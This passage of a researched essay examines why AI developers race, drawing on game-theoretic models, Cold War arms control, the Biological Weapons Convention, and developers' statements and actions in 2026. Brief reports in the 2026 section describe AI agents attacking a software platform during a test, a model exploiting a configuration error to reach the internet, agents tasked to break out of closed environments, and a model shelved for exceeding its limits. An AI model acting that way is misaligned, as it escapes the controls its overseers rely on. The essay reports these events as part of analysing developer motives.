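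So the remedy for mistaken distrust is evidence, and for a prisoner's dilemma it is a penalty. A rival with a strong wish to be ahead is harder to deal with, though a penalty can restrain him too. In the first version of the game, a penalty of 2 would wipe out the lone racer's lead, and holding back would then be better for any value of d. But it is hard to get such a rival to submit to the penalty. He might well sign a treaty, since even he prefers 4 each to 2 each, and then look for a way to cheat.

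Trust is important across the published models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from remarks by the heads of two AI companies, who said they would prefer to pause if all their rivals did. In their model, two firms develop a technology that may permanently end both firms' profits, and each suspects that the other may be the kind of firm that never stops. If trust is low, they race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and both outcomes are stable. If trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop eventually.

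### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how much safety a team would give up to build the first powerful AI. In their model, each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

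In the first case, no team knows how able any team is, including itself. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level s is µ/(en). With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is one half.

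The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

| | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. When abilities are public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is almost none if the second team is close behind. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks when that ability is low.

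This is a difficulty for the error view. Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its choices are and reasons correctly, yet the chance of disaster can be two in three. Telling the teams more about one another can raise that chance. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and people use information about their rivals mainly to make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

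The finding also depends on how reliably the better team wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, so that a weaker state sometimes wins. In their model, public knowledge of abilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, except when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and this usually outweighs the added danger when states discover they are close.

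A later model gives the error view some support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing is the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study when the risk of disaster is low, and restraint is the only one when the risk is high enough. So firms that learn the danger is greater than they thought may stop racing without anyone forcing them. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival has time to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing in turn encourages secrecy.

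Better knowledge of a rival might have kept the atomic bomb project from starting, but it did not stop the project once it was under way. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail. Yet when American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, the work went on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he heard this. He later recalled that the colleagues he asked gave various reasons for staying, most often curiosity about whether the bomb would work. The war with Japan and distrust of the Soviet Union also gave the government reasons to continue, so fear of Germany explains the project's start much better than its continuation.

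Experiments on such races are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people into pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in repeated rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it increased that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that players would take more care when that risk could rise to 90 per cent than when it was capped at 60. They found no difference, and players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices.

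The other player did seem to matter. People chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the patterns. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster or a war would harm others too. A player who speeds up after falling behind may fear losing or may simply want to win, which is the distinction between q and d again.

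### The Baruch Plan

In the spring of 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, an official committee proposed giving control of the technology to an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, relied on openness and Soviet cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no great power could veto. On 14 June he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts for the Carnegie Endowment.

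The Americans wanted inspections to start before they gave up their bombs, but the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the American commitment to disarm "a pinky promise". The talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

Each government was asking the other to hold back alone for a while, which in the game means accepting the payoff of 1. Baruch proposed a penalty, which is the right remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. But setting up either his penalty or Einstein's world court required the trust that it was supposed to replace.

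But fear may not be the whole explanation. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the historian David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would probably have wanted one whatever the Americans offered. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. In a passage quoted in *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they write that radical schemes can win wide support, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical". A frightened government and an ambitious one could both support the plan cynically, one to gain time and the other to keep its lead, so we can't tell from the plan's failure which kind of government Baruch was dealing with.

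### Seventy thousand warheads, then twelve thousand

In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, many fewer than the United States. The United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, which suggests that the build-up did not rest on that mistake alone. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the force was larger than the country needed, and explained that he had to allow for what the Soviets might build later. Accurate facts about a rival's weapons may not be enough to stop a build-up, because they don't show what the rival has yet to order.

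Agreements came slowly. The SALT talks of the 1970s did not fully succeed in cutting arsenals, though the campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues that they opened the way to later treaties that did. From 1988 American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced, without a treaty, that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. Two rivals with a low d should behave this way once q is high enough. The main treaties also set equal limits, which a government determined to stay ahead would have had little reason to accept.

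By the start of 2026 the world's total had fallen to 12,187 nuclear warheads. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) counts about 9,745 of these in military stockpiles and 3,912 deployed on missiles or at bomber bases. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts the deployed warheads at 4,012. SIPRI acknowledges that the same researchers work on both counts, so the matching figures elsewhere in the two counts are not independent confirmation.

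The total number of nuclear warheads still falls every year, but that figure has become misleading. L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that the total fell by 144 in a year while the number available for use rose by 141. SIPRI attributes the decline entirely to the United States and Russia dismantling retired warheads, and expects new warheads to outpace dismantling before long. *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, has expired with no replacement.

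Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that 2025 was the ninth consecutive year of increase, so the rise began while New START was still in force. Much of it took place in China, which no such treaty has ever bound. A two-player game leaves out any third player, and an agreement between two rivals may last only as long as other countries' arsenals stay small.

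### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1972, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and no Russian leader admitted the truth until 1992.

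The incentive view explains part of this well. A state gains more from keeping a weapon once its rivals have given it up, and under this treaty it risked almost nothing by doing so. The Soviets also distrusted the Americans. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme who emigrated to America in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had in fact ended the American programme in 1969, but without inspections Alibek had no good way of finding out. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that Soviet biologists put speed before safety partly because they feared that the United States would catch up. But a side that fears a rival will catch up already thinks it is ahead, so this sounds less like self-defence than Alibek's belief does.

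The best evidence that fear was not the only motive comes from December 1991, when Alibek visited American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the old weapons plants were derelict. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that the Americans had a weapons programme. A state that only feared its rival should have been relieved. Perhaps these officials wanted superiority, or perhaps they wanted to keep their budgets and jobs, which is probably the more common motive.

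Nixon's decision is just as hard to explain on a simple version of the incentive view. He gave up germ weapons three years before the convention, with no assurance that other countries would follow. His advisers thought the weapons were of little military use to a country that had nuclear ones, and feared that poorer states would copy them. If a weapon is as likely to infect its owner's troops as the enemy's, a country can be better off without it whatever its rival does.

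The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow argues in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022) that states keep to such agreements only as long as others do, and that years with few violations reduce their doubts about one another. He was writing about the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, which have inspectors. The germ weapons treaty could not build such a track record, because nobody could tell a year without violations from one in which they were well hidden.

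### Harm without a villain

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a disaster that requires no arms race or rebellious machine. They first explain why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that economies and governments can't run without people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. About 60 per cent of the American national product goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that his soldiers might refuse to shoot.

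If AI systems do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff will lose business to those that don't, and governments that let people make military decisions may fall behind those that leave them to machines. People lose influence over what the economy produces as their wages shrink. Governments that live on taxes from AI companies have less reason to listen to citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so people can't count on one institution to correct another. In the worst case, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in what looks like a rich economy, even though every AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

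This is a prisoner's dilemma with millions of players. A shopkeeper who refuses to automate loses her shop and does nothing to preserve human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing AI revenue. But they add that the more profit companies lose to a limit on AI, the more reason they have to evade it, and that countries with strict limits may fall behind others. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

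The argument shows that the result could come about without anyone intending it, but not that it is likely. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. People would also have to go a long time without using their votes and property to prevent this result, while they still had them. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

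Bad intent is not completely absent, either. Kulveit and colleagues list "Enhanced Control" among the reasons for governments to adopt AI. Unlike human officials, AI systems under control don't build their own power bases or challenge orders on grounds of conscience. A ruler who finds AI attractive for this reason wants domination.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fast, careless development makes gradual disempowerment more likely, even for a country whose opponents aren't racing, so people should lower their estimate of what they would gain by racing. In the game, a rival who expects 5 for racing alone may get something closer to 3. If so, the rivals only think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. This error would be worth correcting, because each rival would then have reason to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

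### Is the wish for supremacy already in the numbers?

A defender of the drive view can accept these calculations but object to their assumptions. Game theory takes what the players want as given and doesn't explain why they want it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that felt no enmity could all choose full safety, and none would gain by choosing less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calculates each country's security as its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's. In such models, the objection goes, people race because the modeller has assumed that they can't bear to see someone else ahead. Aakash Singh Rathore, who wrote a book on AI and extinction, gives a popular version of this objection in a Hindustan Times interview. He blames a global prisoner's dilemma, but also says that "we are building AI in our worst image".

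The objection is right that the enmity needs an explanation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states competing over a risky technology, a state that lags behind a moderately hostile rival does not use the technology unless it catches up. The danger of the race therefore depends partly on how hostile the rivals are, and a treaty that ignores hostility may fail.

But the objection doesn't cover every case. In the version of the game where the lone racer gets 5, d is 0 and both rivals still race. Enmity can also be fear rather than a wish for supremacy. A small country may dread its neighbour's victory because it expects an invasion, and a company may dread a competitor's because it expects to go bankrupt. The drive theorist can reply that fear of invasion makes sense only if somebody wants to invade. That is mostly true, but one such government, or even a false rumour of one, is enough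 to cause the fear. This is a much weaker claim than that everyone has the drive.

Psychologists have measured something close to d. In a standard test, people divide points between themselves and a stranger by choosing one of three options: 480 each, 540 for themselves and 280 for the stranger, or 480 for themselves and 80 for the stranger. Someone who picks the last option gives up 60 points to be further ahead, which on the game's scale requires a d above 0.43. In a 2004 review, Wing Tung Au and Jessica Kwong found that about one person in eight regularly chooses this way. Most of these people were students playing for small stakes, and people who fight their way to the top of a government or a company may well be more competitive.

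Suppose that one rival in eight will always race and that the rest would like to hold back. With only two rivals, q, the chance that the other holds back, is about 0.88, and a rival with no wish to be ahead should hold back too. If one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everybody, that chance falls quickly as the number of rivals grows. For someone facing six others, the chance that none of them is a determined racer is only (7/8)^6, or about 0.45. Even the most peaceable player in the game needs a chance of at least 0.5 to hold back, so a few people's wish for supremacy can make racing the sensible choice for all the others.

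## What do the motives of AI developers show?

If a few determined racers can make racing sensible for everyone else, it matters whether such people run the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general AI systems at a given time). The heads of these companies have published essays about why they build it, a lawsuit has made some of their private letters public, and several of them slowed down for a while in 2026.

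People often don't know their own motives. For *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers to pick the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they chose based on quality, and none mentioned the position. A chief executive who says he builds AI to cure diseases could likewise be sincere but mistaken about his motives.

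His audience also includes investors, employees and regulators. In The Irish Times, Mark O'Connell argues that talk of extinction helps the industry raise money, because a product that could wipe out humanity sounds like one that could make its owners very rich. This is probably true of some of the talk. But if the same executives had called their products harmless, a critic could have attributed that to greed even more easily. Greed can explain both statements, so neither can test the explanation, and Freud's death drive has the same weakness.

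Exposing a motive doesn't refute an argument. Robert Kehoe took the lead industry's money, but Clair Patterson's measurements, not Kehoe's funding, proved him wrong. A motive matters more when people have to take someone's word for something, such as a promise to stop.

### What they say, and what they wrote in private

Developers most often say they build AI for the good it could do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

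This explains why he wants AI to exist, but not why Anthropic has to be at the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company known for being careful attracts good staff, and that its rivals then copy its precautions so as not to lose staff to it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He says it works best for the leading company, but admits that leading also speeds up everyone else. In a footnote, he concedes that it still works to some extent from behind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical blog post by thezvi, uses this concession against him. It argues that if a company can set a good example from second place, the example doesn't justify drawing everyone into a faster race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

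Developers cite fear of a worse rival nearly as often. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI. The founders of each company distrusted the existing ones, and each company added to the competition. This seems to fit the incentive view, but the founders also had to believe that they deserved trust themselves, which Niebuhr would have called pride of virtue.

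Altman's letter became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. The court filings contain better evidence about power than any essay. In September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder, that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought the negotiation had shown otherwise. He reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI to prevent a dictatorship by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind. In the same letter he asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his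 main motivation.

People who knew both men well, and were not writing for the public, suspected them of wanting power. Those people were also bargaining over their own share of it. A founder may want control for its own sake or because he fears what the others would do with it, and Sutskever's letter doesn't show which was true of Musk.

The filings show that money mattered too. In 2017, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Few people would write that to impress others, though the lawyers chose the passage to make him look greedy. Wanting a billion dollars also doesn't rule out wanting to cure cancer.

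Curiosity deserves more attention as a motive. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made much of modern AI possible, told *The New Yorker* in 2015 that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, but that he carried on because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Joseph Rotblat had heard much the same answer from his colleagues at Los Alamos. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman expressed a somewhat similar motive, writing that he loves technology and "technological acceleration" but loves people more. A researcher moved by curiosity isn't trying to dominate anyone, may fully understand the danger, and doesn't need a rival to keep going, so none of the three views describes such a researcher well.

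### Fourteen essays

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to study the public statements more systematically. He listed 19 people with great influence over AI, mostly chief executives and investors, and found 32 articles and book chapters by them that were long enough to analyse. He kept 14, two each by the seven people who had written most, including Altman, Amodei and the investor Marc Andreessen. He then labelled individual sentences for signs of what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the way to solve social problems, and for how the writer dealt with worries about AI.

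Each text's score was its points for the doctrine minus its points against it, per thousand words, with the more important labels counting double. For example, a 2,000-word essay with six sentences that call technology the engine of progress gets six points for them (three per thousand words, doubled).

In ten of the 14 texts, the writer promised a near-utopia and claimed that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the writer admitted a risk and then justified, managed or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The exception, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, admitted no risk. Five of the seven people were more favourable to the doctrine in their later text. The seven differed widely, with Andreessen strongly for the doctrine and Amodei's 2023 remarks on safety policy strongly against it.

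The scoring partly accounts for the figure of 13 out of 14, which makes it less damning than it sounds. A writer who proposes a technical remedy for a risk gets two points for the doctrine. The engineers who tested the Comet in a water tank would have earned those points, even though they were right to seek a technical remedy. The form also affects the scores, because persuasive essays rarely end on an unsolved problem. The study shows that these writers turn to technical answers, which may reveal a blind spot, but the scores don't distinguish a good technical answer from a bad one, or a sincere writer from a cynical one.

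Pérez-Urbina calls the scores a rough guide to closer reading, not a measure of anyone's beliefs, and warns that a writer may have been addressing a different audience the second time. The sample is also small. It covers seven people and omits Musk and Hassabis, who had published nothing long enough to include.

He also treats a signature as evidence. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and of his 19 people, only Musk signed it. Anyone who relied on signatures would have picked Musk as the cautious one, even though he had registered xAI as a company about two weeks before the letter came out.

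### People who would welcome a successor

A few writers on AI hope that machines will replace humanity. The British philosopher Nick Land wrote in the 1990s that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Land finds this prospect joyous, according to the philosopher Vincent Lê's essay *The no-human future* (2026), as quoted in a hostile summary by Science and Culture Today. Land thinks capitalism is well suited to creating a superintelligence and ending the human species, and that people can contribute most by getting out of the way. His view is closer to Freud's death drive than any developer's public statements are, though he expects capitalism to bring about this outcome, not a wish that everyone shares.

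Others reach a similar conclusion more gently. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children, and parents usually hope their children will outlive them. Richard Sutton, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. The American entrepreneur Daniel Faggella would hand over the future only to a "worthy successor", a machine with greater moral value than people have. None of the three wants to hurt anybody. Their view resembles making way for better minds, the second motive Critch and Tsimerman list for people who would destroy humanity, but holding a view about the far future is very different from acting on it.

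Nobody seems to have counted how many developers agree with them. The heads of the leading companies say the opposite in public. OpenAI declared on 30 November 2026 that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future. Andreessen named Land among the "patron saints" of his manifesto, but also insisted there that the machines work for us. Lê thinks that most people who now call themselves accelerationists have dropped the part of Land's theory in which humanity disappears.

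Public statements probably understate how common the view is, because an executive who hoped for human extinction would lose customers by admitting it. Musk has often said that Larry Page, a founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for preferring people to machines. This is only Musk's account of a private argument, and he has competed with Google since. On present evidence, the people who welcome a successor to humanity are a small minority with some influence on how others talk about AI, but their views don't explain why thousands of engineers work on it.

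### Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres think ideology explains more than this. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of AGI to seven related movements whose initials make up the name: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, the first four aim to surpass the human condition, and the other three try to reason carefully about how to do the most good, sometimes over millions of years. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from early twentieth-century eugenics and share its aim of improving the human stock and its habit of ranking people by intelligence.

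Their evidence about funding and personal ties is fairly strong. Investors who worried or dreamed about superintelligence, such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, backed DeepMind early, and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

The most common reply is that the bundle groups people who want opposite things. Ozy Brennan makes this case in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024). Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known rationalist, wants governments to shut down large training runs, while accelerationists want no limits on them. Effective altruists have also spent heavily on mosquito nets, which have little to do with surpassing humanity. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh complained that an earlier version of the argument read like a conspiracy theory and ignored transhumanists on the political left.

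Gebru and Torres can answer that enemies may still share the assumption that AGI is coming and will decide everything. Altman's 2015 letter supports them on this point, since his reason for building AGI was that he believed someone would build it anyway. But this shows only that an idea helped start the race. It doesn't show that eugenics drives the race, just as eugenicists' past praise for genetics doesn't make a geneticist who develops a cure a eugenicist.

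Gebru and Torres's other argument doesn't depend on developers' motives. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a stated purpose under stated conditions, but a system meant to do anything has neither, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems with narrow, well-defined tasks.

### What they did in 2026

What AI developers do is better evidence of their motives than the essays they write, provided the three views lead to different expectations about what they would do. The table lists the expectations under each view for the main events of the year.

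| Event in 2026 | Error view | Incentive view | Drive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | It has found a mistake in the pledge. | Rivals have made no such pledge. | The pledge has begun to get in its way. |
| July: staff publish an open letter on the pace of AI | They want better tests and more research. | They want every company to slow down together. | Leaders ignore it if it threatens their position. |
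| August to October: OpenAI pauses training, then restarts | It stops after an accident and restarts once it has fixed the fault. | It keeps the pause short and asks rivals to match it. | It stops only as far as outsiders can see. |
| September: a researcher resigns from Anthropic | He reports that colleagues don't grasp the danger. | He reports that they grasp it but fear their rivals. | He reports that they want to be first whatever rivals do. |
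| September: OpenAI shelves a new model | It waits until the model passes its tests. | It waits if a failure would cost more than the lost sales. | It withholds the model from customers but keeps the use of it. |
| November: Anthropic delays training | It has learned of a weakness. | It delays only if rivals do, or if delay pays. | It delays only when its position is safe. |

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The incentive view fits this change better than the other two, because the new rule explicitly depends on how close competitors are. But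 an ambitious company could have written the same rule, since the rule lets the company decide what counts as a significant lead.

The July staff letter was called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei borrowed for his essays. One company can't set the pace of a frontier that several share, so even the title suggests that the staff had rivalry in mind.

In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another of its models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier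 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is much what we would expect if the error view were right. But METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that reviewed OpenAI's systems, had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company might say this because competition makes it hard to stop, or because it wants its rivals to slow down. But OpenAI had already paused on its own before it said this, though only for 11 days.

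Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. His statement, quoted at length in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, contains all three explanations. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, which is error. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first, which is rivalry. He also pointed to pride, calling joining the race "a hubristic gamble".

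Coxon had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that staff must stay six before they own their shares. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what it would do under more pressure. His testimony therefore supports the incentive view more as a forecast than as a description of what Anthropic has already done. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

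Hubinger's reply counts against the simplest form of the error view, since he states the danger plainly and still works in AI. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* compares people's attitude to AI with that of a smoker who knows the harm and lights another cigarette. The comparison describes the public's indifference quite well, but it fits Hubinger less well because he says he is working on a solution and because a smoker mostly risks his own life.

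*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his first essay on slowing down four days after Coxon left, and that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Such a quick response is what we would expect if each had privately wanted to slow down but feared to say so alone. But endorsing a slower pace required no sacrifice, and Anthropic released another model ten days later.

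On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. This is weak evidence about motives. A model that exceeds its instructions could embarrass the company that sells it, so a greedy firm and a careful one would both have held it back. How freely OpenAI used the model internally in the meantime would be better evidence.

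OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say they had been warning colleagues about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic also refused to let its own people discuss model designs with METR's staff, even though it had just agreed to give them nearly the access of employees. The two companies have very different leaders but both kept model designs secret, which suggests that they were guarding the designs from competitors rather than silencing critics.

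### Six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the hardest event for a simple version of the incentive view to explain, because in a prisoner's dilemma no company should hold back alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it was very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security and began moving more than a hundred others, though smaller experiments continued.

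Perhaps holding back cost Anthropic little. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, after it raised $81.3 billion, and they rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company ever saw the original date or can check the new one. But it accepts that something was really delayed, because the company's share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October as a risk to investors, and a company can be taken to court for a false statement in a prospectus.

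If a reputation for care attracts staff, customers and investors, a short delay may pay for itself, which is how Amodei says his Race to the Top should work. The payoffs then differ from those in a prisoner's dilemma. But an ambitious company could also have chosen the same six-week delay, so the delay doesn't show whether Amodei would accept a loss that nobody rewarded. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Good publicity could not make up for a company's losses from a delay that long.

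### What would separate the views

An observation helps to tell two explanations apart only if one of them makes it much more likely than the other. Suppose we think it equally likely that a company's leader merely fears his rivals or wants supremacy. If a fearful leader would announce a six-week delay with a probability of 0.6, and an ambitious one with a probability of 0.4, the announcement moves the odds from even to only 3 to 2. Now suppose that inspectors confirm that every rival has stopped, and he carries on. If a fearful leader would do this with a probability of 0.1 and an ambitious one with a probability of 0.8, the odds become 8 to 1 that he wants supremacy. (All four numbers are invented.)

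That second observation isn't possible yet, because nobody can confirm that a rival has stopped. Confirming it would require outside evaluators with real access, and thezvi complains that companies have so far given less access than they promised.

Developers' motives can also be tested by what they do with a secure lead. A leader who fears only his rivals should use it to take more care, while one who wants supremacy should try to extend it. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If so, this counts in his favour, though his company dropped its pledge during the same months. But Anthropic delayed only the release of a finished model, and a company can keep developing the next one in the meantime.

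Developers could also say in advance whether they would want to stop if everyone else verifiably did. Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every country stopped, so Thezvi wants him to say whether a universal pause would be desirable. If he said no, it would not prove that he wants power, because he would still have the other two reasons. At least the last one is open to correction, since Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He would be easier to hold to this if he named the test result that would convince him.

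The 2017 negotiations came closest to testing whether a founder would give up control for the sake of the mission. Musk replied to Sutskever's letter within hours, saying he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. He left its board in February 2018. He may have wanted control, or he may have believed, as he later told the court, that his partners were using his money to start their own business.

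## Do AI systems take on human drives?

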